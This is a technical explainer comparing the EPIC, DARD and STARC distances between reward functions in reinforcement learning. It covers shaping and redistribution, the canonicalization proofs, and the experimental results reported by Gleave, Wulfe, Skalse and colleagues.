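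*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* illustrates the point with two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a 3 × 3 grid. If the agent always moves where it intends to, the two have the same optimal policy, and someone who only watched trained agents might call them equivalent. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy under Cliff changes. The agent now walks along the top row, where the penalty is 1, because in the middle row it risks falling into the cliff, where the penalty is 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, even when the coverage distribution contains only transitions from the grid without slipping.

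R₁ and R₂ are also equivalent only under particular dynamics. If action a always led to y, it would earn 1 under R₁ and −1 under R₂, and the two would rank policies in opposite orders. R₂ and R₃ would then agree that b is better. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that for any reward there is another that differs from it only by redistribution under one transition function, but has a large STARC distance from it under others. The EPIC distance of 0.577 is therefore wrong for this environment, but it reflects a real difference between R₁ and R₂.

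### Tests on hand-made and learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of optimal policies. They also tested the distance on rewards whose relationship they knew. In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin, and another is a shaped version of it. The estimated EPIC distance between such equivalent pairs was below 0.001. ERC gave 0.56 for one of these pairs, because shaping changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on its random starting state. A third method, which searches numerically for the closest pair of equivalent rewards, gave 0.58 because the search was inaccurate.

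"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" estimates EPIC by drawing one batch of transitions from D and a second batch of states and actions for the averages, then querying the reward for every combination of the two. With 32,768 samples per batch, this takes about a billion queries, and 25 comparisons in PointMass took just under two hours. With 4,096 samples per batch, the same comparisons took 17 seconds, and no 95 per cent confidence interval was wider than 0.023. The paper estimates that training policies for all the rewards instead would have taken more than four hours, even with only three runs per reward.

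Gleave and colleagues ran the test on learned rewards in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models on synthetic data generated from the true reward. One learned by regression on reward labels, and another learned from preferences between short trajectories. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward model and a policy together to match expert demonstrations. One AIRL model could depend only on the state, and the other on the state and action.

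A fifth reward, Mirage, is designed to make the comparison methods fail. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, which came from a policy taking random actions, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. It then trained nine policies on each reward and recorded their average return under the true reward. It did this in both the original maze and a test maze with the wall in a different position, where a policy from the original maze would run into it.

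| Reward used for training | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
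| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, the distance clearly separates the two learned models that produced good policies from the two that didn't. It ranks the four models in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and each model's distance varies by less than a factor of two. The distance and the regret also fell together during training. However, four models is a small sample, and they form two widely separated pairs. Within the better pair, the distance is little help in predicting results in the test maze, where the preference model produced better policies than the regression model and even the true reward.

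The AIRL results show why it matters to train new policies separately. The policies that AIRL trained along with its reward models scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. The reward models were apparently adequate on the transitions those policies made, but not on the ones a new policy tried while still learning.

The Mirage reward shows how much the measured distance depends on coverage. Under random or expert coverage, Mirage is closer to the true reward than any learned model is, yet policies trained on it do as badly as those from the worst AIRL model. Neither the random nor the expert policy goes near the mirage often enough to affect the distance much. The mixture of the two goes there more often, because the expert's actions take it around the wall and random actions then move it off the expert's path.

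Gleave and colleagues also tried deliberately bad coverage distributions. One drew the state, action and next state independently, so the point mass jumped about the maze. The regression model's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.128, but the order of the four models stayed the same. This evidence about impossible transitions looks reassuring.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, gave a reason to discount the PointMaze experiment. The true reward in PointMaze depends on the current state and action but not on the next state, so models trained to match it tend to ignore the next state too. If a model ignores the next state, it makes no difference whether that state is reachable, and no reward can be shifted between next states. The experiment was therefore unlikely to reveal a problem with either kind of redistribution.

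The experiment was also an easy test for shaping because, as Wulfe and colleagues point out, the models learned from the unshaped true reward and so contained little shaping themselves. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a regression model and random coverage, the EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.015, and the Pearson distance without canonicalization was 0.007.

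## What does DARD gain by using the transition dynamics?

Wulfe and colleagues expect a reward model to give an arbitrarily wrong score to a home robot teleporting across a room, because its training data contain nothing similar.

EPIC depends on rewards for impossible transitions because its averages draw the next state from the whole state space. In a grid with 32 squares and 4 actions that always succeed, the average for one square covers 128 combinations of action and next state, but only 4 of them can occur. Training did not require the reward model to be accurate on the other 124.

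Wulfe and colleagues accept the reason for this design. They write that if nothing is known about the dynamics, two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions could justifiably count as different. Their method, DARD, is for cases where someone has a transition model and expects the dynamics to stay similar in deployment.

### Averages over nearby transitions

DARD takes the Pearson distance over a coverage distribution, as EPIC does, and changes only how it removes shaping. Let T be a model of the transition function, either exact or learned. Draw an action A from D_A, then S' from T(s,A) and S'' from T(s',A). The transformed reward is

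C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')].

Unlike EPIC's random next states, S' is a state that could follow s, and S'' is a state that could follow s'.

To check that shaping cancels, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. The term R(s,a,s') gains γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The three terms in the expectation gain, in order,

γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s'),

−γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s),

−γ²E[Φ(S'')] + γE[Φ(S')].

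The shaping terms cancel as long as S' has the same distribution wherever it appears, and S'' does too. The transition model T doesn't have to be correct. Wulfe and colleagues therefore conclude that DARD cannot distinguish two rewards that differ only by shaping, even if the transition model is very bad.

With an exact model, R(s',A,S'') and R(s,A,S') involve only possible transitions. The last term, R(S',A,S''), can involve impossible ones, because S'' follows s' and may not be able to follow S'. Suppose the agent in the grid, away from the edges, steps east from s to s'. S' can be any of the four neighbours of s, and S'' any of the four neighbours of s', which gives 16 queries. The action A in each query is the one that leads from s' to S'', so it leads from S' to S'' only in the 4 queries where S' is s'. The other 12 are impossible, although S' and S'' are never more than three squares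 apart. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that these queries are not perfectly in-distribution, but argue that they are much closer to real transitions than EPIC's are.

Replacing S'' in the last term with a state that can follow S' would make the query possible, but it would break the proof because the new state's potential would no longer match the γ²E[Φ(S'')] left over from the term before, and some shaping would remain. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) also identifies this term as the one likely to leave the training distribution. Its alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), replaces the term with an average over the whole sample and adds four more terms to cancel the remaining potentials. Two of those four still pair states that need not follow each other.

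Nyanhongo and colleagues studied rewards known only on a limited sample of transitions. In a simulation with eight states, they shaped a constant reward at random 1,000 times and canonicalized one transition each time. The result should always be the same. With EPIC, the standard deviation of the results was 0 when the sample contained every transition, 2.84 when about a third were missing and 7.36 when about 77 per cent were missing. DARD's results were more stable because it needs fewer transitions. However, the researchers warn that DARD's local averages can make it sensitive to which transitions each sample contains.

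### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal among other moving balls and gets a reward when it is close enough to the goal. In Reacher, a robotic arm moves its tip to a target, with a reward for arriving and penalties for distance and large actions. For each reward, they measured its distance from the true reward, trained a policy on it and recorded the policy's return under the true reward. They repeated the whole procedure, including data collection and reward learning, with five random seeds.

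Two of the rewards are handwritten. One is a shaped version of the true reward. The other, FEASIBILITY, equals the shaped reward on dynamically feasible transitions and returns random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 on all others. Apart from the shaping, FEASIBILITY therefore differs from the true reward only on impossible transitions.

The remaining three rewards are neural networks. One learned by regression on the shaped reward, using real transitions. Another learned by the same regression, but on transitions with a shuffled action and next state, so that its training data resembled the transitions EPIC queries. The third learned from synthetic preferences between trajectories. These are the results when the coverage distribution comes from random actions:

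| Reward | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | Return, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| FEASIBILITY | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled transitions | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression, real transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
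| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on FEASIBILITY do as well as those trained on any other reward in the table, yet EPIC places it far from the ground-truth reward in both environments. In Bouncing Balls, its EPIC distance is 0.642, the same as its plain Pearson distance, which doesn't remove shaping. The two probably match because EPIC averages almost entirely over infeasible transitions, where FEASIBILITY returns noise with mean zero. The averages are therefore near zero, so EPIC's correction barely changes the reward and leaves the shaping in place.

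DARD correctly gives FEASIBILITY a distance of exactly zero, but this is a weaker test than it looks. DARD's last term evaluates the reward on near misses, and any noise there would have produced a small positive distance, so the feasibility check must have accepted them. A learned reward model may well be accurate on near misses too, but the FEASIBILITY result can't show that.

The two regression models give the clearest evidence of the cause. They had the same target and produced equally good policies in Bouncing Balls, but differed only in their training transitions. The model trained on the kind of transitions EPIC queries has an EPIC distance of 0.014, and the other has 0.690. However, this doesn't suggest a remedy for EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues could label these shuffled transitions because their reward was a formula, but demonstrations and logged behaviour contain no such transitions.

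The size of the effect in Bouncing Balls partly reflects the choice of inputs. Wulfe and colleagues gave the networks features such as the squared distance between other balls' positions in s and s', chosen because they go wrong on impossible jumps. In Reacher, the networks received only s, a and s', and the gap between the two regression models was 0.027, compared with 0.182 in Bouncing Balls.

EPIC also misranks the reward models in Reacher. Under random actions, it places the preference model closer to the true reward than the regression model, at 0.165 against 0.182, although the preference model's policies earned 32.8 and the regression model's earned 82.3. The order is the same with expert coverage, at 0.170 against 0.175. The reversal could be due to chance, because the standard errors under random actions are about 0.004 and 0.011, which makes the gap of 0.017 only about 1.5 standard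 errors of the difference. Even so, EPIC doesn't clearly separate a good reward model from a very bad one here, so it is not much use for choosing between them.

In Reacher, DARD ranks the two models correctly under both coverage distributions. Their distances differ by 0.014 with random actions, which is nearly five standard errors, and are 0.184 and 0.251 with expert coverage. The size of a difference is harder to interpret. The 0.014 difference corresponds to a loss of 50 points out of 82. In Bouncing Balls, the preference model is 0.082 further from the true reward than the regression model, but its policies earn only 10 per cent less. A DARD distance therefore has little meaning by itself, and distances from different environments or coverage distributions are not comparable.

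The table contains few learned models, so a further experiment is useful. Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 rewards for Reacher by giving random weights to the distance penalty, the action penalty and the bonus for reaching the target. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns. But much of this pattern comes from the sign of the bonus. When it is negative, the agent learns to stay away from the target, and most reasonable metrics would detect that. Some rewards with small distances still produced poor policies, apparently because the bonus was too sparse for training to succeed in the time allowed.

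### Learned transition models

In these results DARD used the Reacher simulator itself, and for Bouncing Balls a simple model in which velocities stay constant except for the agent's own acceleration. Wulfe and colleagues then repeated the measurements with neural networks trained to predict the next state. In Bouncing Balls the distances hardly changed; the preference model's, for example, went from 0.110 to 0.108. DARD uses only one-step predictions, so the network's errors don't build up as they would over a long simulated trajectory.

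The learned transition model did worse in Reacher with expert coverage. The regression model's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 and the preference model's from 0.251 to 0.210, though their order stayed the same. An expert keeps the arm close to the target, where a tiny movement can decide whether it gets the bonus. The transition model tended to predict next states with the arm's tip too far from the target, often clearly outside the bonus zone. Rewards are easier to learn there, so the reward models looked better than they were.

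More generally, an inaccurate transition model can make DARD overstate or understate the difference between two rewards. If the rewards agree on all possible transitions, a model that predicts impossible ones may make the rewards look different. If they disagree about a rare event, a model that never predicts the event may hide the disagreement. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model trained on data with few collisions. But if the coverage distribution contains collisions, DARD will still detect the difference through the term R(s,a,s').

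### When neighbouring rewards are almost equal

DARD performed poorly in Point Maze, the task in which Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on learned rewards. A regression model had a DARD distance of 0.195 from the true reward under random actions and 0.480 under expert actions. The corresponding EPIC distances were 0.015 and 0.034. Policies trained on the regression model scored −8.0, compared with −4.7 for those trained on the true reward, so the model was imperfect, but a DARD distance of 0.480 suggests a far larger error.

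The cause is again that DARD uses nearby transitions. With short time steps and a smooth reward, these transitions all have almost the same reward, so adding and subtracting their rewards cancels most of the signal but leaves the reward model's errors. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across the whole maze but only 0.01 among neighbouring transitions, and the model makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Across the whole maze, the Pearson distance between the true and modelled rewards is about 0.005. Once DARD cancels the part of the reward that neighbouring transitions share, the signal and error are equally large, and the distance is about 0.38.

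To test this explanation, Wulfe and colleagues made each time step in Point Maze five times longer, so that neighbouring transitions differed more. DARD's distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048, much closer to EPIC's 0.006 and 0.025. For the same reason, they had already lengthened the time step in Reacher from 2 to 5 and added the bonus for reaching the target. The Reacher results therefore come from an environment adjusted to suit DARD. They recommend DARD only where nearby transitions have clearly different rewards in at least part of the environment.

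### Redistribution among possible next states

Let Z be a successor-state redistribution, so that E[Z(s,a,S')] = 0 for every state and action, and suppose T is exact. The terms E[Z(s,A,S')] and E[Z(s',A,S'')] average Z over the real next states of each action, so both are zero. This leaves

C_T(Z)(s,a,s') = Z(s,a,s') − γE[Z(S',A,S'')].

An impossible-transition change Z is zero on every transition that can occur. If the coverage distribution contains only possible transitions, Z can affect the distance only through the last term. This improves on EPIC, whose averages also include impossible jumps from s and s'.

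If Z moves reward among an action's possible next states, the transformed reward still contains all of Z(s,a,s') on the transitions that DARD compares. Knowing the dynamics doesn't remove it, because DARD uses them to choose which transitions to query and never averages R(s,a,s') itself over the action's next states.

In the two-state example, DARD and EPIC give the same distances, because drawing a next state from T is the same as drawing one from the uniform distribution D_S. The distance is 0.577 between the equivalent rewards R₁ and R₂, and 1/3 between the opposed rewards R₂ and R₃. Every transition is possible, so there are no impossible transitions for DARD to avoid.

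The experiments could not have revealed this problem. Wulfe and colleagues used deterministic transition models, in which each action has only one possible next state, so reward could not be moved between possible successors. In the real Bouncing Balls environment, the other balls accelerate at random, but none of the test reward functions moved reward between the possible outcomes.

### Objections from the STARC paper

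Skalse and colleagues also object that DARD's transformed reward is not a shaped version of the original. EPIC adds a function of s, a function of s' and a constant, whereas DARD's last term depends on s and s' jointly. They therefore consider it unclear whether two rewards with the same transformed reward must differ by shaping, and whether a reward and its transformed version give the same policy order.

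There is a short argument that the answer to the former question is yes, provided that the transformed rewards agree on all transitions, including impossible ones. Let Z be the difference between the two original rewards, and let N(s) = E[Z(s,A,S')]. Then C_T(Z) = 0 means that

Z(s,a,s') = N(s) − γN(s') + γE[Z(S',A,S'')].

The right-hand side doesn't contain a, so Z depends only on s and s'. We can repeatedly substitute the equation into its own last term. Each substitution adds some function of s minus γ times the same function of s', and multiplies the remainder by γ, so the remainder shrinks to zero. Summing the added terms gives Z = V(s) − γV(s') for some function V, which is potential shaping with Φ = −V.

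Skalse and colleagues also object that applying the transformation twice may give a different result from applying it once, and that the transformed reward may not have mean zero. These points matter more for proofs than for measurements, because DARD applies the transformation only once and the Pearson distance subtracts the mean. They also mention that DARD lacks a regret bound, which is a more serious problem.

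Skalse and colleagues' one formal result against DARD, Proposition 8, concerns impossible transitions. It states that DARD is not complete in some environments, which means that it doesn't always bound worst-case normalized regret from below. The proof uses three states, and whichever action the agent takes, it moves from s₁ to s₂, from s₂ to s₃ and from s₃ back to s₁. Two rewards are both 0 on these moves. On all other transitions, which are impossible, one reward gives 1 for action a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the other gives the reverse. All policies are equally good under both rewards, so completeness requires a distance of zero, but Skalse and colleagues state that the DARD distance is positive.

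That is true of DARD as they define it, with S and S' drawn independently when the rewards are compared. Six of the nine pairs of states are impossible moves, and with uniform weights and their discount of 0.9, the distance is about 0.998. But Wulfe and colleagues define DARD for any joint coverage distribution, and they sampled transitions from the environments in their experiments. If the distribution contains only the three real moves, with either action, the proof fails. Each state has one successor, so S' is always s' and the last term uses only the rewards of real moves. Both transformed rewards are then 0 everywhere. The correlation is undefined, but under the usual convention that a zero reward stays zero, the distance is 0.

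We can repair the proof by using an environment that branches. The example has two rooms, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and switch, which always succeed. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the two actions have equal weight, as do the four possible transitions. The reward G gives 1 for stay and 0 for switch. The reward G* is the same, except that it gives 9 for choosing stay in room 2 and ending up in room 1, which cannot happen.

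For any move that ends in room 1, the last term averages four queries, and one of them is this impossible event. The extra 8 therefore lowers the transformed reward of such a move by 0.5 × 8/4 = 1:

| Possible transition | C_T(G) | C_T(G*) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Switch from room 1 to room 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stay in room 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch from room 2 to room 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

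G and G* give the same reward for everything that can happen, but the correlation is about 0.71 and the DARD distance is about 0.38. The EPIC distance is about 0.54, so DARD reduces the influence of the impossible event without removing it. If one reward function assigns 81 to that event and another assigns −79, the DARD distance between them is 0.995. Policy values in this example range from 0 for always switching to 2 for always staying, so the counterexample no longer relies on the special case in which all policies have the same value.

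The table also shows that a reward and its transformed version can order policies differently. Under G*, an agent in room 1 should stay there. But under C_T(G*), staying in room 1 forever is worth −1, while switching to room 2 and staying there is worth 0.

If transitions are random, completeness can fail even when no events are impossible. R₁ and R₂ in the two-state example rank policies the same way, so a policy that is better under R₂ is never worse under R₁. The worst-case regret is therefore zero, and no positive multiple of the distance, 0.577, can be a lower bound on it.

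## How do STARC metrics remove redistribution as well as shaping?

Like EPIC, STARC metrics canonicalize and normalize rewards and then measure the distance between them, but their canonicalization removes successor-state redistribution as well as shaping. Only shaping, redistribution and positive scaling preserve the policy order, so two rewards have STARC distance zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so each STARC metric is defined for one environment and one discount factor.

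### The definition

Skalse and colleagues define a family of metrics rather than a single one. To build a member of the family, we choose three things:

1. A canonicalization function c. It must be linear, c(R) may differ from R only by shaping and redistribution, and c(R₁) = c(R₂) must hold exactly when R₁ and R₂ differ only by these two changes.
2. A norm n on the canonical rewards. Dividing by it gives the standardized reward s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)). If c(R) is zero everywhere, s(R) is zero too.
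3. An admissible metric m on the standardized rewards. Admissible means that m stays within constant factors of some norm p, so that ℓ·p(x − y) ≤ m(x,y) ≤ u·p(x − y) for two positive constants ℓ and u.

The STARC distance is then d(R₁,R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)).

The first item rules out some of DARD's problems. Because c(R) differs from R only by shaping and redistribution, it ranks policies the same way R does, and canonicalizing it again has no effect.

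Because c is linear, normalizing its output removes positive scaling. If R₁ and R₂ have the same nonzero standardized reward, then c(R₁) = k·c(R₂) = c(kR₂) for some k > 0. So R₁ and kR₂ differ only by shaping and redistribution, and R₁ and R₂ rank policies in the same order. If both standardized rewards are zero, each reward gives all policies the same value.

Admissibility excludes metrics that exaggerate tiny differences. For example, a function that is 0 for identical rewards and 1 for all others is a metric, but it puts two almost identical rewards as far apart as two opposite ones.

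Skalse and colleagues compare the first two steps to a simpler problem in utility theory. Suppose someone ranks lotteries over a finite set of options by their expected utility. Two utility functions rank all lotteries the same way exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. To pick one representative from each group of equivalent utility functions, we can set the utility of one fixed option to 0 and then scale the list of utilities to length 1. In reinforcement learning, trajectories correspond to options, returns to utilities and policies to lotteries.

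The comparison is imperfect because policies can't produce every lottery over trajectories, and redistribution arises from this limit. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all lotteries over the trajectories from a given state the same way, they differ only by shaping and positive scaling. In the two-state example, a lottery that always reaches x would distinguish R₁ from R₂, but no policy can produce it.

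### VAL, term by term

Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL) is the simplest canonicalization to write down. Fix any policy π, and let V be its value function under the reward R that we want to canonicalize. Then

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' is the random next state after action a in state s. The particular next state s' doesn't appear on the right, so VAL gives the same reward for every next state of an action.

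With R̄(s,a) for the expected reward, as before, the formula becomes

c(R)(s,a,s') = R̄(s,a) + γE[V(S')] − V(s) = Q_π(s,a) − V(s).

This is the advantage of action a, the reinforcement learning term for how much an agent gains by taking a once and then following π, instead of following π from the start.

Redistribution changes neither Q_π nor V, so it leaves the advantage unchanged. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers both Q_π(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference stays the same. VAL therefore gives the same representative to rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution.

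For the converse, we can build c(R) from R in two steps. We first add γV(s') − V(s), which is shaping with V as the potential, and then replace the result by its average over next states, which is a redistribution. If c(R₁) = c(R₂), we can go from R₁ to this common reward and then reverse R₂'s steps to reach R₂, so R₁ and R₂ differ only by shaping and redistribution. VAL is also linear, because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that don't depend on R.

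The average over S' in the formula removes redistribution, and the terms with V remove shaping. Without the average, the formula becomes R(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s'), which still removes shaping but keeps a separate reward for each next state. Without the terms with V, the formula becomes R̄(s,a), which removes redistribution, but shaping still adds γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s) to it.

The average removes both kinds of redistribution. It cancels any exchange of reward among possible next states and gives impossible next states no weight. If an action has only one possible next state, VAL copies that state's reward to all the others. In the two-room example, G and G* differ only on an event that can't happen, so their VAL forms are identical and their STARC distance is 0, while their DARD distance is 0.38.

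Averaging EPIC's canonical reward over the real next states isn't enough to remove redistribution, because EPIC's potential M would still depend on impossible transitions. V depends only on possible transitions because it is a value under the true dynamics.

### Which policy, and in which environment?

π can be any policy, but it must be the same for every reward. Using each reward's own optimal policy would break linearity. In the two-state example, the best policy for R₁ always takes a, which gives advantages of 0 for a and −1 for b. The best policy for R₃ always takes b, which gives −1 for a and 0 for b. These two vectors are perpendicular rather than opposite, although R₁ and R₃ rank policies in opposite orders.

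Skalse and colleagues add that V may come from a different environment, perhaps one designed to make V easy to compute. This still removes shaping, which lowers V by Φ under any dynamics, but it doesn't remove redistribution, because a change that preserves expected rewards in one environment generally alters them in another.

The two-state example shows that V has to be computed in the environment in which we want to compare the rewards. Suppose we instead use an environment where every move leads to y, and compute V for a policy that picks actions at random. Then V is 1 in both states under R₁ and −1 in both states under R₂. If we take the outer average under the true dynamics, R₁ becomes 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b, but R₂ becomes 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b. The two rewards are equivalent, so the distance between them should be 0, but it is 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

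The starting distribution doesn't appear in VAL. Skalse and Abate point out that if two rewards give the same policy order for one starting distribution, they do so for every starting distribution, as long as the agent can reach every state.

### STARC in the two-state example

Let π be the uniformly random policy, and let V be its value function under the true dynamics. Under R₁, the agent earns 0.5 per step on average, and the discount weights add up to 2, so V is 1 in both states. The VAL form of R₁ is therefore 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 for action a and 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for action b.

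| Reward | Expected reward of a | V in both states | VAL, action a | VAL, action b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| R₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| R₃ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Canonicalization replaces the rewards of 3 and −1 that R₂ gives for reaching x and y after a with their average. R₁ and R₂ have the same canonical form, so their distance is 0 whatever norm and metric we choose.

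The canonical form of R₃ is the negative of the one R₁ and R₂ share. Each form has eight entries of magnitude 0.5, so its L2 norm is √2. Dividing by this norm puts R₃ opposite R₁ and R₂ on the unit sphere, at an L2 distance of 2, the largest possible.

EPIC and DARD both place R₂ closer to the opposed R₃ (a distance of 1/3) than to the equivalent R₁ (0.577). We can keep EPIC's Pearson distance and replace only its canonicalization with VAL. The Pearson distance subtracts the mean from the canonical reward, and Skalse and colleagues show that this leaves a valid canonicalization. With this change, the distance from R₂ is 0 to R₁ and 1 to R₃.

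A STARC metric that uses VAL still depends on a coverage distribution, though less than EPIC does. VAL gives a transition the same reward whatever the next state, so the distribution matters only through the weight it puts on each state-action pair, which must be above zero.

The choice of π can affect distances between rewards that are neither equivalent nor opposite. For example, in one variant of R₁, action a earns 3 in y instead of 1. Its VAL form under the random policy is ±0.5 in x and ±1.5 in y, and half its L2 distance from R₁ is 0.23. If π acts at random in x but always takes b in y, the same calculation gives 0.19. Both values are valid, but studies that use different policies can't compare their numbers directly.

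### The smallest representative

Another way to choose a representative is to take the smallest of the rewards that differ from R by shaping and redistribution. Jenner and colleagues did this for shaping alone. Skalse and colleagues call such a canonicalization minimal and note that it gives tighter regret bounds.

For an L2 norm, this choice is an orthogonal projection. Let Y be the set of all rewards that we can produce from the zero reward by shaping and redistribution. Y is a linear subspace, so every R splits in exactly one way into a part R_Y in Y and a part R_X perpendicular to Y. Shaping and redistribution can change R_Y in any way at all, but they can't change R_X. By Pythagoras' theorem,

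‖R‖² = ‖R_X‖² + ‖R_Y‖²,

so the smallest equivalent reward is the one with R_Y = 0. The minimal canonicalization is therefore c(R) = R_X. With 32 states and 4 actions, it projects 4,096 dimensions down to the 96 that determine the policy order.

VAL gives all of an action's next states equal rewards, but the smallest representative doesn't always do so. For a fixed average, a list of rewards is shortest when each reward is proportional to the probability of its next state. The courier from earlier, who averages 10 per parcel and delivers four in five, would get about 11.8 for a parcel that arrives and 2.9 for one that gets lost. This pair has length 12.1, compared with 14.1 for 10 and 10, and 12.5 for 12.5 and 0.

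In the two-state example, both next states have probability 1/2, so the smallest representative treats them equally. VAL gives this representative, which has norm √2, for the random policy. If π always takes a or always takes b, VAL gives a representative of R₁ with norm 2.

Other norms may allow several smallest representatives. Skalse and Abate give the L∞ norm, the size of the largest entry, as an example. In the variant where a earns 3 in y, the entries for y must be at least 1.5 in size. The entries for x can then be 0.5 and −0.5, or 1.5 and 0.5, without changing the maximum.

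### Dividing by the range of policy values

The norm n can be an ordinary one such as L2, but Skalse and colleagues also suggest the range of policy values,

n(R) = max J − min J.

This isn't a norm on the space of all rewards, because it is zero for many nonzero rewards. For example, R₁ − R₂ gives 2 and −2 for some transitions, but every policy has value 0 under it. It is a norm on canonicalized rewards, because a reward with range zero ranks all policies equally, as the zero reward does. The two therefore differ only by shaping and redistribution, and c maps both to zero.

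The range also has the other properties of a norm. Multiplying R by −1 swaps the best and worst policies and leaves the range unchanged. The range of R₁ + R₂ is at most the sum of the ranges of R₁ and R₂, because no policy's value under R₁ + R₂ can be higher than the sum of the best values under R₁ and R₂, or lower than the sum of the worst.

All three rewards in the two-state example have a range of 2, so dividing by it turns the VAL values of ±0.5 into ±0.25. The best and worst policies are then 1 apart under every standardized reward, which matches the units of normalized regret. The L2 norm has no such connection to what policies can achieve, and it can be large because of rewards in states the agent hardly ever reaches. But L2 is easier to compute, since the range requires finding both the best and worst policy.

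### Rewards as directions

The geometry behind these choices uses occupancy measures that now have a separate entry for each next state, so each policy is a point in the same space as the rewards. A reward's J is a linear function on the set of these points, which Skalse and colleagues call Ω. This set is a polytope, a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners. In the two-state example, it is the square of points (p, q), and its corners are the four policies that never randomize.

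Ω has no extent in many directions of the reward space. A reward orthogonal to Ω has the same inner product with every point of Ω, so it gives all policies the same value. These are exactly the rewards in Y. Only the component of R along Ω affects the policy order, and Skalse and Abate show that projecting R onto the directions along Ω is a canonicalization.

An orthogonal projection gives the same function as the minimal canonicalization for the unweighted L2 norm. A reward is in Y exactly when it is perpendicular to every difference between two occupancy measures, so the perpendicular part R_X is a linear combination of those differences. In any occupancy measure, the visits to an action's next states are proportional to their probabilities, so the rewards in R_X are too, which explains the courier's odd pay.

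After we project two rewards onto these directions and remove their scale, they can differ only in the angle between them. On the square, J₁ = p + q and J₂ = p + q both increase fastest in the direction (1, 1), and J₃ = −(p + q) increases fastest in the direction (−1, −1), so R₂ is at 0° to R₁ and R₃ is at 180°. For the variant in which a earns 3 in y, J = p + 3q increases fastest in the direction (1, 3), which is at about 27° to R₁.

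Changing from one policy to another is a step across the square. Two rewards disagree about a step if it raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other, and the range of directions in which they disagree widens as the angle between the rewards grows. Skalse and colleagues write that worst-case regret should be proportional to this angle, and that every STARC metric is equivalent to the angle up to constant factors.

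Worst-case regret is not strictly proportional to the angle between rewards. For the variant at 27°, the worst normalized regret under R₁ is 1/3. It comes from replacing a policy that takes a only in x with one that takes a with probability 1/3 in y and never in x. Both policies have value 1 under the variant, but under R₁ the value falls from 1 to 1/3, out of a range of 2. A reward with J = p − q is at 90° to R₁ and already allows a regret of 1, because always taking a and always taking b have the same value under it. Normalized regret cannot exceed 1, so it stays there as the angle increases to 180°.

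### What does a given distance mean?

The same angle gives different numbers under different versions of STARC. In their main examples, Skalse and colleagues use the full L2 distance, which runs from 0 to 2. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* halves this distance, so the maximum is 1. Skalse and colleagues also list the angle itself as an admissible metric, although it doesn't come from a norm. They set the angle between a zero reward and any other reward to 90°.

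For an angle θ, the L2 distance between two standardized rewards is 2 sin(θ/2), if n is also the L2 norm:

| Canonical rewards | L2 distance | Half the L2 distance | Angle divided by 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° apart | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 90° apart | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Opposite | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One is zero | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

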